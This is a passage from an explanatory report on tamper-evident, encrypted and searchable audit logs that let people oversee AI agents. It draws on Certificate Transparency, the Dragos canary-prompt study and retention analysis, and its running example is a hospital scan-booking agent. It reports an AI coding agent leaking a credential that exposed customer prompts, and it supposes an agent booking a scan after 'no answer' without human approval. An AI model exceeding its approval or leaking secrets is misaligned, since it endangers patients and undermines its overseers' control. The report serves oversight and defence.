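The comparison in the second rule is easy to leave out. A service that only timestamps checkpoints shows that each one existed by a certain time, but it will also timestamp two conflicting versions. An operator buying a "witness" service should ask whether it compares checkpoints or only timestamps them.

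### Certificate Transparency

The largest working system of this kind checks website certificates. A browser uses a certificate, signed by a company called a certificate authority, to confirm that it has reached the real site. But a careless or compromised authority can issue a certificate for somebody else's site. In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued more than 500 fake certificates, which allowed someone to intercept traffic from Iran, according to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*.

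Google launched the first Certificate Transparency log in 2013. A certificate authority submits each certificate to several public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp that commits its operator to adding the certificate. Chrome and Apple devices reject certificates without enough timestamps. Site owners or their monitoring services search the logs for certificates the owners didn't request.

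In 2015 Google's monitor found a google.com certificate that Google had not authorised. Symantec, then a major authority, turned out to have issued more than 100 test certificates for 76 domains without permission, according to SSLMate, the company behind Ayer's monitoring service. By 2017 the logs had shown that Symantec had wrongly issued thousands of certificates, and all the major browsers and operating systems eventually stopped trusting it. The logs also exposed WoSign, a Chinese authority that had backdated certificates. After attackers hijacked the registries for .gh, .sl and .as web addresses in 2026, the Chrome team searched the logs for other affected organisations and blocked the fraudulent certificates, according to Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026).

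The system works only if someone reads the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, an authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to a Cloudflare service, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare admits in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that the certificates were in public logs for months before anyone told the company. Cloudflare is a security company that has run both a certificate log and a monitoring service for its customers, so a hospital regulator with a small staff is unlikely to do better without automatic alerts.

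Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log's operation.

| Failure | Number |
|---|---|
| Promised to include a certificate and never did | 6 |
| Included certificates later than promised | 5 |
| Went offline for days | 5 |
| Signed tree heads that contradicted each other | 4 |
| Lost data | 1 |
| Held an entry that didn't match the tree | 1 |
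| Had its private key stolen | 1 |

The contradictory tree heads are split views, and Ayer traces all four to mistakes. One operator reused its signing key for a test log, another botched a recovery, and a third connected a test log to live data, which ruined two logs. So a contradiction is strong evidence that something is wrong but weak evidence of fraud. After the key theft in 2020, Chrome explained in its notice *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that it treats nearly every incident as if it were deliberate, and relies on several logs so that no single failure is a disaster.

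A single wrong bit can permanently break a log of this kind. In June 2021 Ayer's monitor downloaded 65,569,149 entries from a log called Yeti 2022 and calculated a root that didn't match the signed one. Ayer tried every possible single-bit change and found that one bit in the hash of one entry had flipped before the operator signed the tree head, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. The operator couldn't repair the log without finding a certificate that fit the wrong hash, as Ayer explains in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021). Browsers retired the log, and web users noticed nothing because the certificates also carried timestamps from other logs.

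A hospital may have no spare log to fall back on, but all entries except one would still have valid inclusion proofs. If the hospital couldn't prove entry 6, it would look guilty. It should recompute the root from the stored entries before signing each tree head, ideally on a second machine.

The original Certificate Transparency logs could issue a timestamp immediately and add the certificate up to 24 hours later. They also kept everything in databases that became expensive as the number of certificates grew. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that the logs run by Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, cost nearly a million dollars a year, and that each six-month section took up 7 to 10 terabytes. Downloading a whole log could overload it, so operators imposed limits, which slowed down the monitors.

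The newer design stores the tree as ordinary files, called "tiles", of 256 items each. Any cheap file server can deliver them, and the log does no calculation when someone reads it. The log also adds a certificate to the tree before returning the timestamp, so the promised entry is already there when the timestamp is issued. Let's Encrypt stopped writing to its old logs in November 2025 and planned to shut them down by the end of February 2026. That month, DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed that Chrome stop requiring a timestamp from an old-style log, because operators had adopted the new kind so quickly.

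The new logs still fail, but more safely. On the night of 8 August 2026, one of them, Tuscolo2026h2, rejected most submissions for half an hour after traffic rose and its database couldn't keep up. *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that the log lost none of the certificates it had accepted. In November 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's audit log lost entries for customer actions that had succeeded. An AI operator should follow the newer logs' example and confirm an entry only once it is in a signed tree.

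By late 2026 there were 84 active Certificate Transparency logs, and ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search* had collected 127.4 billion entries from active and retired ones. This shows that Merkle trees can handle the number of entries an AI operator produces.

The next step is to put the proof inside the certificate. Today a browser usually sees only the log's promise. With Merkle Tree Certificates, the authority keeps a log of everything it issues, and a certificate consists of an entry, its inclusion proof, the authority's signature and countersignatures from outside parties. One reason for this design is that post-quantum signatures are large, and it needs fewer of them. Ivezic (2026), in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*, reports that Apple will require three countersignatures. Cloudflare's *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates*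 (2026) announces an authority designed to issue these certificates at scale, and Google plans to begin introducing them publicly in early 2027. Witnesses, which the earlier specification left out, will then be required for a certificate to work.

### Who should be the witness

A hospital can't make its log entries public, as Certificate Transparency does. Some of DigiCert's customers used to keep even their certificates out of those logs because the domain names alone revealed too much. But the hospital can publish its tree heads, and it has three main places to send them.

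| | Witness service | Regulator | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Little computing; a fee if commercial | Little computing, but staff to keep it running | A fee for each tree head, and complicated software |
| Delay | Seconds, plus the interval between heads | The same, if automated | Usually minutes, plus the interval |
| Leakage | The service learns the log's size and how fast it grows | The regulator learns the same | Everyone does, permanently |
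| Dependence | On the service's honesty and survival | On one public body | On the blockchain, and on the software that reads it |

A tree head with an ordinary signature might take 200 bytes. A witness that stored one every minute would need about 100 megabytes a year for the whole hospital, or less than 3 gigabytes if both sides used post-quantum signatures. Reliability is harder to provide than storage, and a witness that is offline for a weekend leaves that weekend's entries unprotected.

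In Mih's draft, the time available for backdating an entry is the interval between checkpoints plus the time the witness takes to respond. With a checkpoint every minute, an administrator would have little more than a minute to change entry 6. The radiographer noticed the pacemaker a week after the booking, by which time changing the entry would have been detectable.

The size of the log reveals how busy the hospital's agents are and when they stopped working. A hospital can probably accept a regulator knowing this, but an AI company might not want competitors to see the same information about its own agents on a blockchain. Mih suggests adding dummy entries to hide the true count, but doesn't specify how.

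A commercial witness depends on the operators that pay it, much as an auditor does. The free networks are still small. transparency.dev counted 15 purpose-built witness devices held by trusted custodians, but a single team was responsible for all of them, and it wanted more independent organisations to join. transparency.dev also lists test witnesses run by Google, whose production witness was still in preparation.

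A regulator is harder for the hospital to influence and already has legal powers to act on a mismatch. But it may be a party to the dispute, for example if the patient claims it approved an unsafe system. It can't forge the hospital's signature, but it could help the hospital by countersigning two versions of the log. A second witness with different interests, such as the hospital's insurer, would make this much harder.

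Supporters of blockchains argue that any list of witnesses has this problem. Zhou (2024) points out in *Witnessing Sigstore’s transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* that an attacker who controls someone's network connection can block the honest witnesses, and that a government could order several of them to comply. Zhou built a working alternative for Sigstore, a public log of software signatures. A program on the Scroll network accepts a new tree head only with a valid signature and consistency proof, and Scroll records its own state on Ethereum, a large public blockchain. Using Scroll was about 20 to 100 times cheaper than writing to Ethereum directly.

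Zhou's argument is sound for software that strangers download all over the world, but it is less convincing for the hospital, whose few overseers can telephone each other to compare tree heads. Zhou also agrees with much of the usual case against blockchains, including the fees and complexity. Checking the data independently isn't easy either, since the reader has to verify the current state of Ethereum and then follow the evidence down through Scroll. The regulator plus one independent witness seems the better choice, with a blockchain as an extra for operators whose own government might want the log changed.

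Some AI systems can't use any of the three because they are out of range of a network or forbidden to contact one. *PALA-1* (Verteletskyi, 2026) proposes a log format for AI and robot controllers in this position. Their logs have to rely on a hash chain, so an overseer should copy the latest hash by hand whenever the machine is within reach.

### What the proofs leave open

A witnessed log shows that an entry hasn't changed since the first witnessed tree head that covers it. The hospital can still cheat in some ways without being detected, and those ways depend on when it acts.

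| What the hospital does | Would witnesses expose it? |
|---|---|
| Changes entry 6 after a witnessed tree head covers it | Yes |
| Deletes a witnessed day and recomputes the rest | Yes |
| Shows the regulator and the lawyer different logs | Yes, if both require enough countersignatures |
| Changes entry 6 before the next tree head | No |
| Writes "approved" when nobody approved | No |
| Never writes entry 6 | No |
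| Runs a second agent with a separate, secret log | No |

Mih describes the result of witnessing false entries as "a perfectly witnessed set of false records". For entry 6, the remedy is still the clinician's own signature.

halo-record's documentation goes too far on missing entries. It correctly lists "never write a record at all" as a way to cheat, but then presents the witness as the way to prove completeness. A witness can prove only that nobody removed an entry that the hospital had already committed to, which is a narrower kind of completeness.

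Signed receipts can expose some omissions. In August 2026 a draft submitted to the IETF recommended that a log return a signed receipt whenever it accepts an event. If the event never appears under a later tree head, whoever holds the receipt can publish it as evidence. If the clinician's device sent the refusal to the log and kept the receipt, the hospital could no longer quietly drop the refusal. The hospital could still decline to issue a receipt, and the clinician would have to notice that it was missing.

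Certificate Transparency protects better against missing entries because browsers reject unlogged certificates, so an authority gains nothing by leaving one out. The hospital's booking system could likewise refuse any request from the agent that lacks an inclusion proof for the approval and a witness's countersignature on the tree head. An agent that skipped the approval would be unable to book, and the hospital could not fill in the log after the booking. This would add a short wait to each booking, and urgent cases would need a bypass that creates its own log entry. The check also has to be outside the control of anyone who might want to hide a booking. Browsers are independent of certificate authorities, but the hospital runs its own booking system and could switch the check off.

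## Keeping log contents secret while overseers can search them

The witnesses in the previous section never read an entry, so they add very little risk of a leak. But an investigator has to read some entries, so either readable text or the keys to decrypt it must exist somewhere. In 2026 thieves were looking for such text at the companies that run AI models.

### Two million prompts with a fake secret in each

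From July to November 2026, researchers at Dragos, an industrial security company, sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained links and credentials that appeared nowhere else, including working keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use the keys, so any attempt to use them meant that someone had read the prompt. Dragos could trace each attempt to the exact prompt, model and privacy setting, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. Dragos's chief research officer reports the results in a post, *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026).

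Many customers reach a model through a router, which passes each request to one of many companies that run models (inference providers). To map these routes, Dragos put the address of an image on its own server in each request, and any system that fetched the image revealed itself. Dragos also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wrapped the error message from the next one, which exposed the chain. Several hundred of the roughly 2,000 routes included a system that Dragos couldn't identify.

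*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dragos found attackers stealing data from three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, which contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to add users of their own. The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

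Sellers on one marketplace collected prompts without having to break in. The marketplace gives each request to the cheapest seller, so they listed models at low prices and switched on ordinary request logging. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and typed them into a server's login by hand. A router was also sending some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers.

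An unnamed Chinese AI lab fetched links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. It did so for about two-thirds of the prompts marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR). ZDR is a provider's promise not to store prompts and outputs after answering, though *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) more carefully describes it as a promise not to store them "routinely".

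After the study, the router OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

### Why a retention setting may not have helped

Some of the keys stolen in the largest breach came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. A retention setting controls only what a provider keeps after it answers, so it couldn't have protected a request that someone copied on arrival.

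This inference is reasonable, but KBY Technologies points out that the cause isn't confirmed. The evidence also comes from different providers. The rejected requests were at the one with the largest breach, while the reported thefts of ZDR prompts were at the other two. Those two may also have had an intruder at the point where requests arrive, or they may have stored prompts they had promised not to.

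Attackers can steal data even if it isn't stored. At a provider called Phala, an intruder took over a server that was running without its full protections and could read requests as the server processed them, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*.

Another limit is that the method detects thieves only if they use the bait. It would miss someone who collected medical records and ignored the AWS keys, so three breached providers is a minimum. Dragos hasn't named them, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the findings or work out how common such breaches are.

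A fetched link is also weaker evidence than a used key, because an automatic scanner may have opened it. One case is harder to attribute to a scanner, because someone posted the secret link from a prompt in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link. KBY Technologies concludes that someone had a stored copy of the full prompt, but a stored list of links would also explain the visits.

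In November, the Chinese AI company MiniMax said its security monitoring had copied links from some forwarded requests into its security logs and automatically opened some of those links (*OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件*, 2026). Some of the requests were marked ZDR (zero data retention). MiniMax has since deleted the links and turned the mechanism off on the routes it identified. In this case, keeping a security log violated a privacy promise, and an AI operator could easily make the same mistake with an audit log.

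### Other leaks in autumn 2026

In October, the AI aggregator 302.ai was found to have left a database unprotected on the internet, exposing more than 18 million files, including chat records, according to *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026). In November, Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, disclosed its second security incident. It exposed customer data and some chats with Notion AI, the assistant in the note-taking program Notion, according to *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

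Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that an AI coding agent at Together AI, another provider, exposed customers' prompts. The company had saved samples of the prompts for software testing, with authorisation, in a private online repository. The agent then put a credential for that repository into public code, and an intruder used it to download the samples, including five decoys that security researchers had planted.

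In a break-in at NEAR AI, the access keys of two customers were exposed in logs, according to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026).

The hospital can learn the most from the Together AI case. An audit log can be very well protected while a developer's sample of it is stored elsewhere with almost no protection. Any export from the log should therefore have an owner, an expiry date and the same encryption as the log.

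### Removing secrets before the software writes them

Attackers can't steal sensitive data from a log if the software never wrote it there. The software has to remove that data before it writes an entry, because entries in an append-only log can't be deleted later.

Secret detectors look for known patterns, such as the fixed prefix of an AWS key, and for strings that seem too random to be words. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak et al., 2023) tested nine tools on source code that contained known secrets. Gitleaks found the most but missed 12% of them, and TruffleHog, which came third, missed 48%. These results may not apply to prompts, where people write things like "the password is the ward name plus 22".

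Removing names is a separate problem. Norgeot and colleagues (2020) built *Philter*, a program that removes identifying details from clinical notes. On notes from the University of California, San Francisco, it missed about 0.5% of the identifying text. If it missed each identifying word independently at that rate, a record with 20 such words would have about a 10% chance of leaking at least one.

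Only 46% of the strings that Gitleaks flagged were really secrets. If the hospital deleted everything such a tool flagged, the overseer would also lose harmless strings, perhaps including the session number that links entry 7 to the booking system's log. A good compromise is to replace the flagged text with a marker showing its type and to keep the original, encrypted, for a short time in case someone needs it.

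Withholding credentials from the agent and the log is better than relying on detection. The gateway can log each call before adding the booking system's credential, so neither the agent nor the log ever holds it. The overseer loses nothing, because the log can still record the ID of the credential used. This doesn't help when a clerk pastes a password into a prompt. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) recommends blocking secrets on the user's own computer before any AI service receives them. McDaniel's employer sells a tool for this, but the advice is sensible because a customer can't control a prompt beyond the first company that receives it.

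### Replacing names with tokens

Tokenisation replaces a name or number with a meaningless label. For example, a patient becomes T-88 throughout the log, and a separate table links T-88 to the patient. The label has to be random or come from a hash that uses a secret key, because a thief can find the number behind an ordinary hash by hashing guesses until one matches.

If a patient always has the same token, the safety team can see that the agent booked T-88 three times in one week without learning who T-88 is. A thief can see the same pattern, and one who knows that a neighbour had a scan on 21 January could find the matching token and then see the neighbour's other visits in the log.

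Giving the patient a new token each month limits this, but an overseer who wants to follow a patient across several months then has to ask whoever holds the table. If the hospital loses the table, nobody can identify the patient. The table is also a very attractive target, so it should be in a different system from the log, with different administrators.

### Separate storage and separate keys

Most oversight doesn't require the text of a prompt or medical record. The analyst who counts bookings made without approval needs only the time, the type of event, the tokens and the outcome. The hospital can keep this metadata in the main log and the content in a second store, linked by hashes, as Agent Flight Recorder does, but the overseer then has to work with two systems.

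The hospital can encrypt each piece of content with its own random key and encrypt that key with a master key kept on a separate machine. If a regulator is entitled to see only entry 4, the hospital can release only that entry's key. Each key is 32 bytes, so the keys to 500 entries take up 16 kilobytes.

It could instead use one key for each patient. An investigator could then read a patient's whole history with a single key, but that would reveal too much if the dispute is about one booking. To erase a patient's records, the hospital could destroy the key, making all of that patient's entries unreadable. The software would have to encrypt entries that concern several patients, such as a waiting list, under more than one key. A practical combination is to give every entry its own key and store that key encrypted under the patient's key, so that the hospital can release either the key to one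 entry or the key to the patient's whole history.

Encryption can also create a new way to cheat. With the widely used AES-GCM method, someone who controls the keys can create one encrypted text that decrypts to different messages under two different keys. Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues (2018) used this in *Fast Message Franking* to get around Facebook's system for reporting abusive messages. The trick usually leaves some gibberish in each message, but file formats often hide it.

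In principle, then, the hospital could commit an encrypted entry 6 to the witnessed log and decide later whether to release the key that reveals "approved" or the one that reveals "no answer". Every inclusion proof would succeed whichever key it released. The hospital can prevent this by including a hash of the right key in the entry before the next tree head, and the regulator should require this.

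### Decryption that needs several parties

If a single master key decrypts the logs, a thief who steals it or an administrator who abuses it can read them all. Shamir (1979) showed in *How to Share a Secret* how to split a key among several holders so that any group of a chosen size can rebuild it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose the key is the number 42 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The hospital chooses a random slope, say 17, and draws the line

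f(x) = 42 + 17x

The holders receive the points f(1) = 59, f(2) = 76 and f(3) = 93. Any two points determine the line, and the key is its value at x = 0. From 59 and 93, for example, the slope is (93 − 59)/2 = 17, and the key is 59 − 17 = 42. One point alone is consistent with any key. Real systems do the same arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the size of a share reveals nothing about the key. If k of n shares are needed, the key can still be recovered after n − k shares are lost, and it stays secret if k − 1 are stolen.

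Rebuilding the key from its shares puts the whole key on one machine, where an intruder could steal it. Threshold decryption avoids this. Each holder uses their share to compute a partial result, and these results combine into the readable entry without anyone holding the whole key.

Who holds the shares matters as much as the mathematics. If hospital managers hold two of the three shares, the hospital can read the whole log without telling anyone and can refuse to open it for a regulator. A better arrangement would give one share each to the hospital, the regulator and an independent escrow company. The hospital and the escrow company could handle routine investigations, and the regulator and the escrow company could open the log if the hospital refused.

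This makes reading the log slower, and an investigator can't wait for an escrow company to respond while a patient is in surgery. For emergencies, the hospital needs a second way to read the log that one senior clinician can use alone, limited to a few entries and followed by a compulsory review.

### Searching encrypted entries

Separate keys help an overseer who knows which entry to look for. Overseers often don't know, and decrypting a million entries to find the three that mention a pacemaker would defeat the purpose of encrypting them.

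Waters, Balfanz and colleagues (2004) designed a solution in *Building an Encrypted and Searchable Audit Log*, and built it for a log of database queries. It uses identity-based encryption, a kind of public-key encryption in which any piece of text, such as the word "pacemaker", can serve as the public key. Only someone with a master secret can work out the private key that belongs to the word. Applied to the hospital, the method works like this:

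1. The logger picks a random key K and encrypts the entry with it.
2. It extracts the keywords from the entry, perhaps "MRI", "T-88" and "pacemaker".
3. For each keyword, it encrypts a fixed marker together with K, using the word as the public key, and stores the result beside the entry.
4. An investigator who wants to search for "pacemaker" asks an escrow agent, who holds the master secret, for the matching private key.
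5. The investigator tries that key on the stored keywords. Wherever the marker appears, the word matches, and K opens the entry.

As with other public-key encryption, an intruder who takes over the logging machine can't read old entries, and can't search them either. The investigator can open only the entries about pacemakers. Several parties can share the master secret, so that none can authorise a search alone. Waters and colleagues also describe a faster version that uses only secret-key methods, but in that version the logger holds the secret, and anyone who steals it can search everything.

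Searching this way has several drawbacks. The software extracts keywords when it writes the entry, so a search for "pacemaker" finds nothing if the software missed that word or the record says "PPM" (permanent pacemaker). An empty result is therefore weak evidence that no such entry exists. Searching is also slow. If a log has a million entries with eight keywords each, and each test takes a millisecond, a full search takes more than two hours on one processor core. Finally, the private key for "pacemaker" also works on future entries. The logger can limit each key to one month by adding the month to each keyword, but the escrow agent would then have to issue a separate key for every month of the investigation.

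The original method also relies on elliptic curves, which may be among the cryptography that AI has recently weakened. A hospital can re-sign old entries with a newer method, but it can't re-encrypt a copy that somebody has already stolen.

### What searches reveal

Encrypted search still leaks information to anyone who can watch it happen. An employee of the storage company, for example, may see which encrypted entries each search returns and whether two searches were the same.

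That can be enough to guess the words. If a search returns 312 entries, and the hospital's published statistics give 312 MRI bookings for the month, the search word was probably "MRI". Cash, Grubbs and colleagues (2015) developed such attacks in *Leakage-Abuse Attacks Against Searchable Encryption*. The attacks work best when the attacker already knows a lot about the documents.

*All Your Queries Are Belong to Us* (Zhang, Katz and Papamanthou, 2016) describes an easier method for an attacker who can add text to the log. Suppose the attacker has a list of 4,096 words that an investigator might search for. They number the words in binary, which takes 12 digits, and send the hospital 12 letters. The first letter contains every word whose first digit is 1, the second contains every word whose second digit is 1, and so on. The agent copies the letters into the log. When an investigator searches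 for a word on the list, the attacker sees which of the 12 letters match, and this gives them the word's binary number.

Each of these letters would contain 2,048 unrelated words, so limiting the keywords per entry makes the attack harder, though the attacker can send more, shorter letters. In an investigation of a staff member, the search word alone may reveal who is under suspicion.

The regulator can hide its searches by downloading the whole encrypted log and searching it on its own computer. This takes little bandwidth and computation for one department's log, but a lot for a large AI provider's. The escrow agent still learns the search word because it has to issue the key for it.

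Overseers can instead decrypt and search the logs inside protected hardware, which hides its memory even from the machine's administrators. The hardware can sign a certificate of exactly which code is running. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that clients can check the certificate before they send anything, and outside auditors can review it later. Overseers could then use ordinary full-text search, including for words that were not indexed in advance.

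The certificate doesn't show that the code is free of bugs. The intruder at NEAR AI exploited a flaw in the software that runs the models, and could have watched requests during processing, including those in the company's "confidential" mode. A search service would need much less code than a model server, so it should be easier to secure. But a flaw in it would be worse, because the service would hold the key to the whole log.

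### Controlling and logging access to the log

Access to logs should depend on the task. A safety analyst could have permanent access to metadata but need approval to open content, with each approval covering only named entries and lasting perhaps three days. Exporting thousands of entries should need a separate permission, because hardly any investigations require it.

The hospital also needs a log of who has read the log. Each entry should record the reader, the time, the search or entries requested, the case number, who approved the request and how much the system returned. The hospital should log failed requests too. Since snooping looks like ordinary work, somebody has to compare the access records with the cases each analyst was working on.

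If the software that displays entries also writes the access log, an administrator can avoid being logged by reading the database directly. *Making Decryption Accountable* (Ryan, 2017) proposes a stronger arrangement, in which a protected device decrypts something only after receiving proof that the request is in an append-only log. Under this arrangement, the key server would release the key to entry 4 only after receiving an inclusion proof for the access entry. Nobody could then read entry 4 through the key server without leaving a record, though the record can't show what they did with the text afterwards.

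An access log also needs protection, because a recorded search for "D-052" reveals that someone is investigating that clinician. The hospital can protect the log without creating an endless series of further logs by keeping medical content out of it, sending its tree heads to a witness, and letting an outside auditor read it.

Logging every search may discourage legitimate ones. Analysts who have to justify each search will follow fewer hunches, and hunches sometimes uncover serious problems. For metadata searches, asking for a short reason but not requiring prior approval seems about right.

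### Summaries in place of raw chats

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that leaked documents showed people reading ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts could include sensitive personal information. An overseer who only wants to know what people use a system for could read summaries instead of the prompts.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system that shows analysts groups of similar conversations, such as "help with job applications", and how common each group is. A model first summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out personal details. The system groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system then drops groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. In a test on about 20,000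 artificial chats with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Clio found patterns that no single chat would have revealed, including a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. The minimum group size that protects unusual people also hides unusual failures, which is a problem for audits. One dangerous MRI booking among 50,000 routine ones would never form a group. The hospital could use such summaries to learn what staff ask the agent for, but would still need the individual entries to investigate harm. A model also has to read every raw chat to write the summaries, so the chats must be readable somewhere.

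Removing names from chats protects people less than it used to. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, without their names. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, gave 24 of the interviews with scientists to widely available models that could search the web. The models linked six interviews to specific published research, which in some cases identified the scientist. Scientists are easier to find than most people because they publish their work, but the method required no special skill.

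*Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on a larger scale by matching pseudonymous online accounts to the people or accounts behind them. In the best result, 68% of the targets were identified and 90% of the matches were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none. A single hospital session contains less text than years of online comments, but it may contain rarer facts. "Pacemaker, lower-back pain, works nights at the bakery" could be enough for anyone in a small town to identify the person. The hospital should treat a transcript without names as confidential, not as anonymous data it can publish or give to a vendor.

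### What each reader sees in the hospital's log

Suppose the hospital adopts most of these defences. The gateway keeps its own credentials out of the log, and tokens replace the names in the metadata. Each piece of content has its own key, and two of the three key-share holders must cooperate to release it. The regulator in the table has approval to read the whole session. The thief has a copy of the log and the content store, but not the keys or the token table.

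| Entry | Safety analyst on a routine review | Regulator with an approved case | Thief with a copy of the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Session start | Time and model version | The same | The same |
| 2. Staff prompt | The clerk's token | The clerk's name and full prompt | A token and scrambled text |
| 3. Request for the record | The patient's token and which parts of the file the agent requested | The patient's name and the full request | The same as the analyst |
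| 4. Record returned | Version number and hash | The medical record | Version number, hash and scrambled text |
| 5. Proposal | That the agent proposed a scan | The scan and any recorded reasons | That the agent proposed a scan |
| 6. Human approval | "Approved" or "no answer", and a token | The clinician's name and the request they saw | The same as the analyst |
| 7. Booking call | Whether the booking matches the approved request | The exact scan, date and time | Whether the booking matches the approved request |
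| 8. Confirmation | Whether the booking went through | The full confirmation | Whether the booking went through |

Without reading any medical details, the analyst can see that the agent booked a scan after "no answer". To find out whether the agent knew about the pacemaker, the analyst has to request the key to entry 4 and give the case number. The regulator doesn't have to trust the hospital's copy, because it can check each encrypted entry against a witnessed tree head before decrypting it.

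The thief gets nearly everything the analyst sees, but no medical record or working credential. The exposed data includes the times of T-88's visits and the fact that the hospital's agent sometimes books scans without approval, which might interest a blackmailer or a journalist. The hospital could also encrypt the metadata and give the analyst a key. This would help if a thief stole a disk or backup, but not if the thief had taken over the analyst's account.

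The hospital can also use Dragos's method of planting a few fake credentials in its content store. If somebody tried to use one, an alarm would alert the hospital that a thief had read the store, perhaps months before anyone noticed the missing copy. The regulator should hold a sealed list of the fakes so that the hospital can't later claim that an inconvenient entry was one of them.

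## How long to keep entries, and how to erase them

Thieves can't steal deleted entries, so deleting entries early protects patients without relying on keys or passwords. It also limits what a court can order the hospital to hand over. But people often discover a problem long after it began, and investigators then need the old entries.

### What a longer retention period gains

An invented example shows the trade-off. An operator writes a million entries a day and deletes each one after T days. Incidents come to light after a random delay that averages 60 days and follows an exponential distribution, meaning that an undiscovered incident is equally likely to surface on any given day, however old it is. The first entry about an incident still exists if the delay is shorter than T, which has a probability of

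1 − e^(−T/60)

| Retention period | Incidents whose first entry still exists | Entries a thief could take |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 39% | 30 million |
| 90 days | 78% | 90 million |
| 180 days | 95% | 180 million |
| 365 days | 99.8% | 365 million |

Extending the retention period from 30 days to 180 preserves the first entry in another 56% of incidents but exposes 150 million more entries. Extending it from 180 days to a year preserves the first entry in less than another 5% of incidents and exposes another 185 million entries.

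If the expected loss from theft grows in proportion to the number of entries held, the best period is

T = μ ln(B / μK)

where μ is the average delay, B is the daily value of having every first entry available, and K is the daily cost of holding one more day's entries. With an average delay of 60 days, doubling the value of the evidence adds only 42 days to the best period. Doubling the delay has a larger effect, and would lengthen a best period of 180 days to about 277. An operator should therefore find out how long its incidents go unnoticed before it argues about how much they matter.

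### How long intruders go unnoticed

The best figures on how long attackers go unnoticed come from break-ins to computer networks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. In 2025 the median intruder was inside a network for 14 days before anyone noticed. For espionage the median was 122 days, and some intruders who used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days. Kutscher warns that organisations that keep logs for the usual 90 days can't find out how such an intruder got in.

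IBM's annual study of 602 breached organisations (IBM, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge*, 2026) found longer delays. On average, organisations took 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it (SecureWorld, *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, 2026).

Putting these delays into the formula gives very different answers:

| Retention period | Median of 14 days | Median of 122 days | Average of 183 days |
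|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 77% | 16% | 15% |
| 90 days | 99% | 40% | 39% |
| 180 days | Over 99.9% | 64% | 63% |
| 365 days | Over 99.9% | 87% | 86% |

The 14-day column is too optimistic. If delays with that median followed an exponential distribution, only about one intrusion in 400 million would go undetected for 400 days. In reality, most intrusions are found quickly, but a few go undetected for a year or more. The operator should plan for the slow ones, since almost any retention period is long enough for the others. An operator that kept entries only for the AI Act's six-month minimum would lose the first entry in more than a third of espionage cases.

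An AI system's mistakes may take more or less time to discover than a break-in. The radiographer noticed the pacemaker within a week, but if an agent quietly gave follow-up scans low priority, people might not notice until some of the patients became seriously ill.

The operator also has to stop deleting the relevant entries as soon as an investigation begins. Otherwise the earliest evidence could disappear during the 64 days it takes to contain the incident. This pause is usually called a hold, and the operator should test it in advance because deletion often runs automatically in several systems at once.

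### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) favours shorter retention. Its data-minimisation rule lets an organisation collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Its storage-limitation rule lets the organisation keep that data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, such as when the organisation no longer needs it. In the hospital's log, these rules protect the clerk and the clinician as well as the patient.

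The erasure rules are mostly compatible with a legal minimum retention period for logs. Article 17 of the GDPR makes exceptions for data that an organisation must keep by law or needs for legal claims. The European Data Protection Board, where the EU's privacy regulators agree on common guidance, says organisations must erase personal data once it has served its purposes and any regulatory retention periods have expired.

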